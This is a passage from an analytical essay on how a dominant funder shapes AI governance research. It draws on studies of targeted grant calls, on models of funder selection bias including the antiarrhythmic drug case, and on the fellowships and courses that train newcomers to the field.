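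Scientists in Sweden who were refused could often keep working on the subject. Mancuso and Broström expect that many found other funders, and those with permanent university posts could continue without a new grant. The political scientist with an expiring contract might shift her interests toward the call's subject while writing her proposal, then be refused and leave research. In a field with a dominant funder, calls may therefore change more people's interests than a study of publications could detect.

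### Why other studies seem to disagree

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, examined targeted calls from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, and found that it takes a substantial amount of expected funding to get scientists to change direction even slightly. Myers (2024), in a set of lecture slides called *The Economics of Science*, puts the elasticity at about 0.1, which means that a ten percent increase in expected funding would change scientific similarity, the measure of direction, by about one percent.

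Myers arrived at this figure by looking at who applied to which calls. Across some 20 million pairs of a scientist and a call, the scientist applied in only about one in 1,800. Scientists responded to the size of the budget, but much more to how similar the call was to their existing work. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top one percent for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

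The size of the awards also suggests that most scientists are reluctant to change direction. In the online appendix to *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers reports that first-year awards from targeted calls were about 9 percent larger than awards from NIH's open competitions in the same research area. If scientists changed direction freely, they would crowd into any call that offered better terms until the advantage disappeared. Some of their reluctance may reflect a dislike of the particular subjects, since NIH staff told Myers that they use targeted calls to fill gaps where they have no active grants.

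Swedish scientists shifted their research for no money while American ones demanded a lot, but the two studies measured different things. Myers measured how much money it takes to bring someone to a call, whereas Mancuso and Broström followed people who had already applied. Those applicants were probably close to the subject to begin with, and their shift of 0.12 standard deviations was small. A funder can apparently get many small shifts very cheaply, while a large one is expensive.

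American scientists who disliked a targeted call could also enter NIH's huge open competitions, which accept proposals on almost anything related to health. An AI governance researcher whose main possible funder excludes her subject has no such alternative. It probably takes less money to get her to change subjects, because she compares changing with leaving the field rather than with a grant for her current work.

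Two other studies did find that funded researchers change direction. Madsen and Nielsen (2024), in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, followed 10,475 British grantees in physics, engineering and bioscience. Some held thematic grants, whose aims the funding agency had proposed, and others held grants for aims they had proposed themselves. Those with thematic grants changed their interests more than comparable scientists with the other kind, but both groups tended to drift back toward their original interests after their grants ended.

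In *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research*, Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues (2026) compared scientists who had grants from the US Department of Energy or the National Science Foundation with matched controls. After the award, the funded scientists' research moved closer to the grant's subject than the controls' research did. The effect was largest for ARPA-E, an energy program that explicitly tries to attract scientists from outside clean energy, and smaller for general calls from the National Science Foundation.

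Much of the disagreement with Sweden disappears once one looks at who was compared with whom.

| Study | Groups compared | What could cause a difference | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mancuso and Broström | Refused applicants and similar scientists who didn't apply | Applying, or already heading that way | Refused applicants moved more |
| Mancuso and Broström | Winners and refused applicants | Winning, or how the panel chose | No clear difference |
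| Madsen and Nielsen | Holders of thematic grants and holders of grants for their own ideas | Anything about thematic grants, including applying for them | Thematic grantees changed more, then drifted back |
| Popp and colleagues | Funded scientists and matched controls | Winning, and probably applying as well | Funded scientists moved more |

If most of the controls in the energy study had never applied for the same grants, the comparison combines the effects of winning and applying with any head start that applicants had. Mancuso and Broström would have found much the same as Popp and colleagues if they had studied only the winners, because Swedish winners shifted too. They could see that the money might not have been the reason only because they also studied refused applicants. The British study has the same problem as the energy study. Its thematic grantees had all applied to a call on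 a set theme, so some of their shift may have begun while they were writing their proposals.

Comparison groups can't explain all of the difference between the two studies. Mancuso and Broström report that Myers found winners moving toward a call more than losing applicants did, whereas their own Swedish study found no such difference. They also say that the shift Myers found faded within about five years, though Myers describes it as persistent in lecture slides. The results may differ because the two studies measured similarity differently. Supervision may also matter, since Mancuso and Broström suspect that the Swedish foundation's contracts and evaluation forms did little to keep winners on the subject. Coefficient Giving's staff stay in touch with grantees, so its funding may have more effect.

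It is also uncertain whether the shifts last. The Swedish data stop five years after each call, which may be too early to show the kind of return to old subjects that Madsen and Nielsen found. Researchers can return only if they still have jobs in which to study those subjects.

### When only the proposal changes

An applicant can also satisfy a call by relabeling research she had already planned. For example, someone studying errors in software that decides welfare claims could present the project as a test of how governments learn about AI failures, which is close to incident reporting, one of the AI governance call's subjects. Where relabeling is common, a list of funded proposals will overstate how much of a field's research is on the funder's subjects.

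The requirement for a theory of change probably makes relabeling easier, since one well-written paragraph can link many kinds of research to a catastrophe. Other parts of the AI governance call make it harder. Open Philanthropy preferred projects with a specific audience and a clear list of questions, along with examples of nearby questions the researcher would leave out. It also suggested asking whether any plausible result would have concrete implications for strategy or policy. An applicant who has promised a report for a national security agency and said which questions it will answer can't easily hand in a study of welfare offices instead.

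Relabeling can lead to real change for the same reason. A researcher who promises a chapter only to please the funder still has to write it, and it may turn out to be the part people read.

The Swedish study avoids the crudest form of this problem because Mancuso and Broström compared the calls with published papers, not proposals. They still relied on the words in titles and abstracts, and a scientist can add a fashionable sentence to an abstract without changing the experiment. But grant winners have more reason to do this than refused applicants, since they may have to report to the funder. Relabeling should therefore have made the winners' papers look more like the call than the refused applicants' papers did. That didn't happen, so relabeling was probably not a large part of the result.

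Madsen and Nielsen sorted papers into topics by citation patterns, which are harder to distort with a passing mention of a subject. A paper on welfare software that mentions catastrophes once will still mostly cite other work on welfare software. A similar check would suit AI governance. One could also remove the introductions from a sample of funded papers and ask readers who don't know who paid for the research what question the remaining text answers. If the readers seldom mention catastrophic risks and the original proposals nearly always did, the funder has changed the proposals more than the field.

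### Would AI governance researchers move further?

The best evidence comes from sciences in which changing direction can require a new laboratory. Myers notes that single pieces of biomedical equipment routinely cost more than $100,000, and that specialized knowledge also makes it hard for researchers to switch. Coburn adds that limited research capacity and a shortage of reagents, particularly for diseases of low-income countries, can prevent a switch. A political scientist who moves from studying city governments to national ones needs no reagents or machines, just some new contacts and a few months of reading.

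It seems to follow that a similar call should move AI governance researchers further than biologists. The field is also young, so many of its researchers have no long publication record on one subject to protect. This is an inference from how the work is done. Nobody seems to have repeated the Swedish comparison for AI governance, and several things could make the inference wrong.

Many applicants may already have cared about catastrophic risks before they saw the call, in which case it couldn't have moved them toward the subject. Others have specialized expertise that makes it hard to change subjects. A lawyer who has spent fifteen years on antitrust, for example, can't become a specialist in chip security over a summer. The application may also take too little work to change anyone much. Mancuso and Broström think that people move because of the ideas and contacts they develop while preparing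 a proposal. Coefficient Giving suggested spending at most an hour on the first form and expected the full proposal to take two to six hours for applicants who already had a plan. A few hours of writing won't produce many new ideas, although a week spent on the recommended reading might.

When changing subjects is easy, the change can also be short-lived. A researcher who switched to the funder's subject in three months can switch back just as quickly, or move to the subject of the next call. AI governance might therefore show larger shifts than biomedicine and also larger reversals, at least among people who can find other funding.

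Coefficient Giving has most of the records needed to test whether its calls for proposals change what applicants study. It knows who applied, what they proposed and whom it refused. With the applicants' consent, outside researchers could compare those proposals with what the same people published before and afterward. A change in October 2024 is especially useful for this. The funder raised its bar because its staff were short of time, and began turning away some applicants it would previously have invited to write a full proposal. If similar applicants who were invited just before then later moved closer to the funder's subjects than those turned away, even without receiving a grant, the most likely reason would be the invitation and the proposal they wrote in response.

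## Choosing whom to fund: how a field can shift although no one changes their mind

After a call closes, the funder's choice among applicants can by itself change a field. Suppose the political scientist had insisted on studying only cities. The foundation could have turned her down and funded a colleague who had studied national procurement since graduate school. The colleague would have hired an assistant and published more papers, and could have truthfully said that the foundation had no influence on the work.

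In the invented field of 100 researchers, selection raised the share who study catastrophic risks by 14 percentage points in a single round of grants. The results of later rounds depend on how the winners use the money and whom newcomers learn from. In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, Holman and Bruner (2017) analyzed those later rounds for drug research. They argue that a sponsor can bias a whole scientific community without corrupting anyone in it. This requires that researchers already use different methods, that the community rewards productive people, and that the sponsor can choose whom to pay.

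### How cardiology came to trust a dangerous class of drugs

In the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats because they believed this would prevent heart attacks. In 1989 a randomized trial called CAST found that the drugs didn't help and sharply raised patients' odds of dying. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

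The Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown, who first proposed that suppressing arrhythmias might save lives, warned in 1979 that the common drugs could make arrhythmias worse and that most patients with arrhythmias needed no treatment. His group treated only high-risk patients and judged a drug by whether fewer of them died. The researchers Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle were more hopeful, and judged a drug by whether it suppressed the irregular beats. They could get an answer in days or weeks, while a study of deaths took years and cost far more.

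Drug companies looking for academic partners went to Morganroth and Winkle. Manufacturers held a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should evaluate these drugs and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. One speaker called it "unreasonably expensive" to measure whether a drug prevented cardiac deaths, and another argued against using Lown's system for grading patients in research. People who disagreed attended but were not on the program. Over the next few years the companies kept funding studies that counted suppressed arrhythmias, and the method became the default even among researchers who took no industry money. The funded researchers published a great deal and went on to write textbooks, organize symposia and sit on FDA advisory panels.

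In 1986, with industry funding, Morganroth recommended much the same methods as he had in 1978. Holman and Bruner conclude that companies paid researchers like him because they already held their views, not that the money produced those views. Winkle's case also fits this conclusion. When he found signs of deadly side effects, he changed his mind and began testing the drugs more rigorously, and the companies canceled his contracts.

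But Winkle's case also complicates the argument, because any cardiologist who heard about the canceled contracts had a reason to avoid studying deadly side effects. A researcher who did so would have been responding to the money. Holman and Bruner accept that conflicts of interest existed but don't think they were the main cause of the disaster. We can't determine from a historical case how much these conflicts contributed and how much the choice of whom to fund did.

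### A model in which money can't corrupt anyone

Holman and Bruner therefore simulated a community whose members, by design, pay no attention to who funds them. They adapted a model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman. Twenty researchers choose between two treatments, A and B. In the drug case, A means leaving the patient alone, which succeeds 50 percent of the time, and B is the drug, which succeeds 45 percent of the time. The researchers don't know these figures. Each round has three steps:

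1. Every researcher tests whichever treatment they currently think is better. Some are more productive than others, and baseline output ranges from 50 to 100 trials a round.
2. Researchers share their results with the colleagues they are connected to. Everyone then updates their beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new data.
3. With a probability of 2 percent, one researcher leaves and a newcomer arrives, with random beliefs and a random output. The newcomer copies the method of someone already in the community. The chance of copying researcher *k* is E*ₖ* / ΣE, where E*ₖ* is *k*'s output and ΣE is the total output of everyone the newcomer could copy.

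A method here is a way of deciding whether a treatment has worked. Holman and Bruner give each researcher a personal success rate for each treatment, drawn from a bell curve around the true rate. A wider curve means methods differ more. Someone who counts suppressed arrhythmias might record a success in 52 percent of patients who take the drug and 49 percent of those who don't. The researcher reports these results honestly, but they favor the wrong treatment.

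A drug company then funds everyone whose method overstates the drug's success rate by more than a set margin. If the margin is 3 percentage points, the company funds anyone who would record success with the drug more than 48 percent of the time. The funding adds either 20 or 100 trials to a researcher's output each round and changes nothing else about them.

Because of this extra output, the funded researchers' colleagues immediately see more results that favor the drug. Over time, newcomers also become more likely to learn the funded researchers' methods. Suppose a newcomer copies one of two researchers, with a probability proportional to the number of trials each runs. If both run 75 trials a round, each has a 50 percent chance of being copied. If a company gives one of them 20 extra trials, that person's chance rises to 95/170, or about 56 percent. With 100 extra trials, it rises to 175/250,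 or 70 percent. The same calculation applies to a community of 20 in which one person has just left and five of the remaining 19 use methods the company likes.

| Extra trials for each funded researcher | Chance of copying the funded one of two | Chance of copying one of five funded among 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 26% |
| 20 | 56% | 31% |
| 100 | 70% | 45% |

A newcomer who copies a funded method also qualifies for funding, which makes the next newcomer more likely to learn a funded method. If the first newcomer copied one of the five funded people and someone with an unfunded method then left, the next newcomer would have six funded people to copy and 13 others. With a boost of 100 trials, the chance of learning a funded method would rise from 45 to 52 percent. Sociologists call this process, in which success brings resources that lead to more success, cumulative advantage.

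In the simulations, communities often settled on the worse treatment even when the company gave nothing, because some methods favored it by chance. This happened more often when the methods differed more. A boost of 20 from the company made communities noticeably less likely to settle on the better treatment, and a boost of 100 reduced the likelihood further. When everyone used the same method, the company could not choose researchers by their method, and its money had no such effect.

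The simulated researchers do change their minds about the drug, because their colleagues keep showing them favorable results. But they all keep the methods they had when they joined the community, and the company chose them for those methods.

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, object that the company in Holman and Bruner's model knows in advance how likely each researcher is to produce favorable results, which no real sponsor can know. They suspected that this assumption was producing the bias, so they built a model with 100 scientists and a sponsor that starts without this knowledge. The sponsor funds scientists, sees their results, and becomes more likely to fund those whose results it liked. It still makes half of its choices at random so that it keeps learning.

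The bias persisted, which surprised Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto. When the company was the only funder and methods varied widely, it could stop the community from agreeing on the truth, and sometimes led it to the opposite conclusion. Adding a second funder that chose people at random made this harder. In this version, no newcomers copy anyone's method. The company wins simply because scientists without funding don't do experiments. A researcher with no university salary, in a field with a dominant funder, is in a similar position.

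### Why a second funder can make the bias worse

Adding a second, independent funder to offset one sponsor's bias can make a research community less likely to reach the right answer. This happened in Holman and Bruner's model when they added a public agency that has no interest in the drug and funds any researcher who runs more than 75 trials a round.

The agency rewards output that the company has paid for. If baseline output is spread evenly between 50 and 100 trials, half of the researchers without company money pass the agency's threshold of 75. A researcher who gets 20 extra trials from the company needs only 55 of their own, so about 90 percent of company-funded researchers pass. The agency thinks it is backing the most productive people, and in a sense it is, but it mostly gives a second grant to people the company chose. When Holman and Bruner had the agency ignore trials paid for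 by the company, the agency's funding made the right answer considerably more likely.

Many of the real industry-funded cardiologists also held NIH grants. That fits the model, though some of them would surely have won the grants without industry funding.

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto doubt that a real agency could tell which work to ignore, because researchers often disclose industry money poorly. This is less of a problem when a foundation publishes its grants, as Good Ventures does. But even with a full list of grants, an agency would have to guess how much a think tank would have written without several years of general support.

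### From methods to questions

The model also applies to problem choice if we replace the researchers' methods with the questions they study. For example, some researchers may study how cities buy AI software, while others study how national governments do. If a foundation funds more of the national work, the researchers doing it publish more and hire more assistants, who learn to ask the same questions. The field can shift toward national questions in this way even if no one involved is wrong about anything.

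Holman and Bruner built their model so that A succeeds more often than B, so they can say that its researchers went wrong. That judgment doesn't carry over to research on cities and national governments, because there is no comparable measure of which deserves more study, and there may be no single right balance. A philanthropic funder also usually has no product to sell. It may be paying for the national question because that question matters more, in which case its choice of whom to fund improves the field. Holman and Bruner's arithmetic would also apply to a sponsor that liked Lown's methods, and that sponsor would presumably have helped cardiologists find the truth sooner.

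Persuasion also works differently for problem choice. In the model, each favorable trial is evidence about the drug, so colleagues are right to take it into account. Ten papers on national procurement may make that subject look more important than it is, but they are not evidence that cities don't matter. Most of the effect on problem choice therefore has to come from who gets jobs and who trains newcomers.

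The original model may understate the effect of funding decisions. In the model, company money only increases what researchers can do, and those without it carry on as before, whereas a dominant funder's refusal can end a researcher's job. But newcomers to a policy field don't necessarily learn from whoever publishes most. Many enter through fellowships and courses, which may make them less likely to copy prolific researchers, or much more likely if the dominant funder also pays for those programs.

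Selection also requires researchers with different interests. Interests in AI governance varied widely around 2020, when few people in the field shared Open Philanthropy's focus on transformative AI. A funder with a minority interest can expand that minority quickly by paying for its work. Once most of the field shares the interest, choosing whom to fund changes the field less.

### A funder that only wants the best work

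A funder can narrow a field even if it has no favorite subject. Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* models a field as a hilly landscape. Each spot is a possible project, nearby spots are similar projects, and a spot's height is the importance of what a scientist would discover there. All the scientists are equally skilled. Each project takes two to seven years, and the scientist then proposes the most important project next to it. A single funder chooses between these scientists and new applicants, who start at random spots. Anyone it refuses leaves the field.

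The version of this funder that resembles peer review can recognize only projects close to existing work, and it picks the most important of those. Avin sets the limit at two steps on the landscape, partly because of a study by Boudreau and colleagues, which found that reviewers scored proposals highest when about half of the key terms were new to the literature. Scores fell steeply when more than 70 percent were new.

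Avin simulated 50 years at a time and added up the importance of everything the scientists found. On large landscapes, a funder that drew lots did better than one modeled on peer review, which picked the best projects it could recognize. So did a funder that spent half its money on recognizable projects and drew lots among unfamiliar ones for the rest. The peer-review funder did worse because it could judge only what was familiar, so important projects in unexplored areas had no chance. Its preference for important work wasn't to blame, since an imaginary funder that could see the importance of every project did very well.

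These results depend on how far away the funder can recognize projects. The lottery kept its advantage at two or three steps, and the half-and-half scheme kept an advantage at four or five. Avin also averaged only five runs for each comparison of total importance.

Sakamoto (2023), in *Is Lottery a Better Way of Resource Distribution Than Baseline Funding?*, points out a bigger weakness, which is that Avin's newcomers arrive at random spots, so a funder that draws lots gets a constant supply of fresh ideas. Real newcomers mostly train with people already in the field and start near their teachers. In Sakamoto's model, giving every scientist a small equal sum worked better than a lottery when few newcomers came from other disciplines, and about equally well when many did.

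AI governance draws people from law, computer science and political science, so its applicants are probably more varied than those in an old laboratory science. But Avin's funder receives applications from all over the landscape, whereas Coefficient Giving finds most of its grantees itself and can't investigate people or projects its staff have never come across.

### What grant records and interviews add

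The models show that selection can shift a field, but not how often it does. Madsen (2021), in *Powerful Priorities or Inbuilt Incentives?*, looked for signs of such a shift in the records of seven British research councils and 15 Danish funders. Madsen describes the data as about 65,000 grants, though the two samples add up to 59,820. A quarter of the grantees received 82 percent of the money in Denmark and 77 percent in Britain. When Madsen sorted Danish research into some 4,000 narrow topics, a quarter of them received about 79 percent of the money.

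The best-funded people also tended to work on the best-funded topics. Among the top 5 percent of British grantees by total funding, more than 80 percent had worked on at least one of the best-funded 5 percent of narrow topics, compared with 22 percent among the bottom 5 percent of grantees. Researchers seldom moved far from the subjects of their first grant. The typical similarity between a British researcher's first grant and later ones was between 0.5 and 0.75, on a scale where 0 means no overlap and 1 means an identical mix of subjects.

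We would expect roughly this pattern if funders changed the mix of topics mainly by choosing people. But some of the link between well-funded researchers and well-funded topics comes from how it is calculated. A very large grant raises both its holder and the holder's topic in the rankings, and someone with five grants will cover more topics than someone with one. The gap between 80 and 22 percent would probably remain even if every funder chose recipients at random. Madsen argues that concentrating money on a few people tends to reduce the diversity of topics, but doesn't claim to have shown a cause, and thinks the influence probably runs in both directions.

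A study by Stoeger and colleagues, which Madsen cites, comes closer to showing selection by topic. Scientists who worked on the least popular fifth of genes were about 12 percentage points less likely to win further funding than those who worked on the most popular. Applications from scientists working on unpopular genes may have been weaker for other reasons, but reviewers may also have felt safer with familiar genes.

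Madsen also measured how much public and private funders' priorities overlap in Denmark. The correlation between topics' rankings by private funding and by public funding was 0.53 for narrow topics and 0.67 for broader ones, where 1 would mean a perfect match. *Concentration of Danish research funding on individual researchers and research topics* (Madsen and Aagaard, 2020) attributes the concentration to a mixture of overlapping priorities, a shared emphasis on excellence, and a lack of coordination. Madsen observes that funding can end up more concentrated than any single funder intended.

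Researchers described their experience of this in the ten Copenhagen interviews by Kladakis and colleagues. The scientists in the foundation-backed centers had also won grants from other private foundations, the national research council and the European Union. One of them said that reviewers look at the CV, and that a group's strong publication record reassures them that the money will be used productively. Winning a prestigious grant had itself become a mark of success, and some thought it now counted for more than a paper. A scientist from the ordinary department said that at the faculty "the rich get richer and the poor get poorer."

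The scientists described several ways selection could change the faculty's research without changing anyone's mind. Scientists at the center had no formal teaching duties. Those in the department who couldn't raise research money could keep a permanent post by teaching more, but this left them less time for the publications that might have won the next grant. One department scientist said that the university recruited people in the foundations' areas of interest while "the rest are being pushed out." Another reported that the faculty no longer had any physiologists in a certain specialty because the area had no commercial potential.

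Some scientists also changed what they studied, so selection doesn't explain the whole shift. A department scientist had begun to switch topics more often in search of one that would attract money, and a center scientist, whom the funders had favored, was moving from curiosity-driven work toward drugs that would be easier to sell. These are only perceptions, and the less successful scientists had an obvious reason to blame the funding system. But the center scientists, who had no such reason, described much the same cycle.

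Kladakis and colleagues suggest that private money may draw public money toward the same subjects. If a foundation's grants produce good publications, and public funders reward good publications, the foundation gets more research on its subjects than it pays for. This is very close to Holman and Bruner's second-funder result, although Kladakis and colleagues' ten interviews can't show how much public money shifted.

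### Does selection explain the shift in AI governance?

If selection explained most of the change in AI governance, grantees would usually have been interested in catastrophic risks before their first grant. Organizations that received early grants would also supply many of the field's later supervisors, reviewers and advisers.

The public record partly fits this account. Open Philanthropy's early grants to named researchers suggest that it was looking for people who already had relevant interests, and it has since funded GovAI, which trains newcomers. But any sensible funder entering a tiny field would start with the few people who knew the subject. The record also doesn't show what the field would look like if the money had gone to other people.

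Like Holman and Bruner's public agency, Coefficient Giving gave a lot of weight to track record in its 2024 call. In a young field, many applicants with a long track record will have built it on earlier grants from the same funder. A researcher who was turned down in 2021 may well have less to show in 2024 than one who was funded, and a grantmaker who compares their CVs fairly will still be rewarding the earlier choice. Coefficient Giving does need some evidence that applicants can do what they propose, and past work is probably the best evidence it has.

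Other donors may add to the effect. Those who take Coefficient Giving's advice tend to follow its judgments, and those who choose independently are likely to notice organizations that already have good staff and well-known reports. A donor who funded capable people that Coefficient Giving had refused would have a different effect, but would first have to find them.

Nobody seems to have published a study that follows individual AI governance researchers and compares those who stayed in the field with those who left. Such a study could use much material that is already public. It could list everyone who published on the subject in 2020, sort them by research question, and check who was still publishing on it in 2026 and who had funded them. Selection would explain the shift well if most of the people who studied present uses of AI had left, but poorly if they had stayed and moved to catastrophic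 risks. So far the evidence supports only the claim that the conditions for selection exist.

A grantmaker could fairly answer that its job is to choose promising work. A foundation that refused to favor some questions over others would be wasting its money. Even Madsen, who thinks the British and Danish systems concentrate money too much, agrees that not every problem merits the same attention. If catastrophic risks from AI are as serious as Coefficient Giving believes, a field that studies them more than it did in 2020 has improved. Researchers with other interests can seek funding from universities and governments, which also pay for work on AI policy. Kladakis and colleagues similarly accept that narrowing at one institution needn't harm research overall if others cover the rest.

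That is a good defense of each grant, and perhaps of the whole portfolio. It is a weaker defense of relying on one funder's judgment, because selection makes that judgment harder to check over time. A foundation that wants to know whether it has the right priorities will ask the experts. After ten years of grants, many of the experts will be people it chose, and others will have trained with them. Even if they are all independent-minded and honest, their agreement will be weaker evidence than it looks, because the foundation was more likely to fund people who already agreed with it.

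Cardiologists were eventually able to correct this because CAST found more deaths among patients taking the drugs, even though industry-funded researchers had leading roles in the trial. AI governance has no comparable trial. Years without a catastrophe won't prove that the field is giving catastrophic risks too much attention, since people will disagree about whether the work prevented one. If the field is giving them too little, the evidence could come too late to be useful.

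## Fellowships, courses and reading lists: how newcomers learn which questions count

A dominant funder also affects who joins a field and what they learn first. People who want to work in AI governance often take a free online course and then do a fellowship lasting a few months. Coefficient Giving helps pay for several of the best-known programs through field-building grants, which are meant to bring people into a field. Many newcomers haven't chosen a subject yet, so a few weeks of reading may affect their later work more than a call for proposals affects an established researcher's.

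Suppose one of the political scientist's students has written a thesis about a city welfare office that bought a faulty AI system. He takes an online course in which most of the readings are about far more powerful systems, and they convince him that such systems matter more than he had thought. When he applies for a fellowship, he presents the thesis as an early case of a government that didn't understand what it was buying, and he gets in. His supervisor is open about knowing a great deal about testing advanced models and very little about cities, so the student picks a project on testing. The project goes well, and the supervisor recommends him to an institute that needs someone for similar work.

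Everyone has treated him well, and he likes the job. But none of the people who helped him could have helped much if he had kept studying welfare offices.

### How small preferences add up

The range of questions that newcomers study can narrow at each step into the field, even if nobody wants it to: admission to a program, the course reading, an expert's supervision of their first project, and help finding a job.

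Programs with few places prefer applicants who will make good use of them. Applicants who already care about a program's main subject have read more about it and tend to write better applications. Reviewers also find it easier to trust a reference from someone they know. A short course has to leave out nearly everything, so its teachers assign what they consider most important. Students learn from the assigned material which questions the experts take seriously, and they seldom know what the teachers left out.

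Supervisors give their best advice on their own subjects, and a fellow with three months and no publications has good reason to follow it. Programs also like to report that their alumni found work in the field. If most of the jobs involve one kind of question, a program that favors applicants who are likely to get jobs will favor those who want to work on that kind of question.

An invented example shows how these steps can combine. Newcomers start out evenly divided between wanting to work on catastrophic risks and on present uses of AI, and each step multiplies the odds in favor of catastrophic risks by 1.25. One step turns the 50–50 split into about 56–44, a shift of about three people in a class of 50, which a teacher would hardly notice. After four steps the odds are 1.25⁴, or about 2.44 to 1, so about 71 percent of the newcomers end up working on catastrophic risks.

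The example overstates the effect if the steps overlap. If a course admits only people who already agree with its reading list, the readings won't change anyone's mind, and training would be another form of selection. We couldn't tell from a list of alumni who all study the same subject whether the course had persuaded them or had selected people who already agreed.

### What the programs ask of newcomers

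**BlueDot Impact** is a British nonprofit that runs free online courses and has received funding from Open Philanthropy. Its *AI Governance Fast-Track* was aimed at policy staff who suddenly had to answer questions about AI, engineers who wanted to change careers, and students. It also encouraged people who fit none of these descriptions to apply.

BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance Course* describes an earlier version of the main governance course, which had eight weeks of reading and discussion followed by a four-week project, at about five hours a week. One of its readings, a guide for British policymakers that BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Fundamentals* offers as audio, covers AI from design through everyday use to its longer-term spread. A student interested in welfare software could have fit that topic within the guide's scope.

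BlueDot Impact's *Governance Course* (2025) covered standards, regulation and foreign policy. It presented its readings as a way into "understanding how to reduce extreme risks," while noting that there was much uncertainty and debate. In 2026 BlueDot Impact recommended that newcomers start with AGI Strategy, a 25-hour course of reading and discussions among about eight people. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can.) The course covers the incentives behind AI development, the risks, and ways to contribute.

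A newcomer who would once have spent about 60 hours on governance may therefore now begin with 25 hours on the strategic situation. A shorter course is easier for busy people to take, and AI had changed a lot in the meantime. But it covers fewer questions, so the choice of readings matters more. Like Open Philanthropy's call for proposals, the 2025 course allowed disagreement about how to reduce extreme risks, but it was organized around that problem alone.

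**GovAI** is much harder to get into. It had 81 three-month fellows in 2025 according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), or 74 according to the director's introduction to the report. Applications nearly doubled to 18,000 that year. If all of them were for these fellowships, about one in 220 succeeded. GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, and its funders included Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

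GovAI's research fellows choose their own topics. According to its *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*, they spend two weeks exploring the field, then settle on a proposal with input from a supervisor from GovAI's staff or network. Other staff help them decide which project would be most valuable. GovAI also selects fellows partly for judgment, including the ability to prioritize between research directions. This is a sensible criterion, but reviewers can hardly assess an applicant's priorities without comparing them with their own, and someone who ranks city procurement above biological weapons may seem to have poor judgment.

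The results are still varied. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* describes one fellow's study of how Chinese online media discuss Western essays about transformative AI. GovAI's 2025 publications included work on jobs, the cost of data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and what local officials in the United States think about AI. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2024* lists the AI Now Institute among former fellows' later employers. That institute is best known for criticizing the power of technology companies and the harm AI does now. About 60 percent of alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship.

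GovAI also has an applied track for work other than research, such as communications and program management. GovAI or a partner organization proposes the projects, and GovAI names Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy among the organizations that have proposed some. Neither appears among the summer 2026 examples in GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*.

Horizon pays fellows to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a 2023 Politico article, reported that Open Philanthropy had effectively created Horizon the year before and had set aside nearly $3 million for what became its first group of fellows. When it was published, more than a dozen AI fellows were in place, and three senators who led work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow for AI or biosecurity.

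Horizon and Open Philanthropy said they didn't screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risks. Politico found a document from August 2022 in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. The same document said the program valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. These statements are compatible, since a program can mention a funder's interest without rejecting anyone who lacks it. But some people with other interests may have decided not to apply after reading about the funder's interest.

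Horizon fellows do the work their host office assigns rather than picking research questions, but their training can still affect which problems and remedies come to mind when a senator asks for options. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried that a focus on existential dangers would draw lawmakers away from bias, misinformation and privacy. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the program doesn't pursue particular policy goals. He also said that offices need their own technical experts partly so that corporate lobbyists don't overpower them. Without Horizon, some of these offices might have had no one who understood AI, rather than a fellow who worried about bias.

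**Astra**, a fellowship at the Constellation research center in Berkeley, has the closest ties to the funder. Open Philanthropy's *Constellation Programmatic Activities and Operating Expenses* records two grants totaling $16.75 million for work that includes fellowships. Its *AI Safety Support Astra Fellowship* lists another $617,000 for Astra participants. Astra's 2026 stream for strategy and governance pays $8,400 a month.

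Constellation expects the strongest applicants for its *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream* to have "deep familiarity with catastrophic risks from AI." It prefers people who have compared the importance of different causes, for instance as grantmakers, and encourages applicants to include a reference from its network if they can. Most fellows work on topics related to their mentor's research priorities. A few work independently on subjects that Constellation considers exceptionally important, such as preventing a small group from using AI to concentrate power.

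In June 2026, Constellation's Astra Fellowship listed 34 mentors for strategy and governance, and 13 of them (38 percent) worked at Coefficient Giving. Their share of the projects may differ, since some mentors may take several fellows and others none. Grantmakers can be excellent mentors, because they read many proposals and know where good work is missing. But a fellow who works with one starts a career on questions that someone at the funder thinks are important. In the other programs, the funder's staff mostly influence the questions less directly.

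| Program | Who it looks for | Who settles the question | Role of Coefficient Giving's staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot courses | Almost anyone considering the field | The people who choose the readings | None listed |
| GovAI, research track | Strong writers with relevant expertise and good judgment | The fellow, with a supervisor's input | None listed |
| GovAI, applied track | People with practical skills, such as communications | GovAI or a partner organization | Have proposed some projects |
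| Horizon | People who can advise on technology policy | The host office | None in screening, training or placement, according to Open Philanthropy |
| Astra, strategy and governance | People who know catastrophic risks well | Usually the mentor | 13 of 34 listed mentors |

One person may go through several of these programs, or teach in one and study in another. Jamie Bernardi co-founded BlueDot and ran its course, then held fellowships at GovAI and IAPS (IAPS, *Jamie Bernardi*). A manager of research programs at Constellation had managed research at two other fellowships and been a fellow at GovAI. Such movement is normal in a small field, and it spreads good teaching methods. It also means that when a newcomer hears the same advice in three programs, the advice may reflect the opinion of a single group.

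### How a community passes on its ideas

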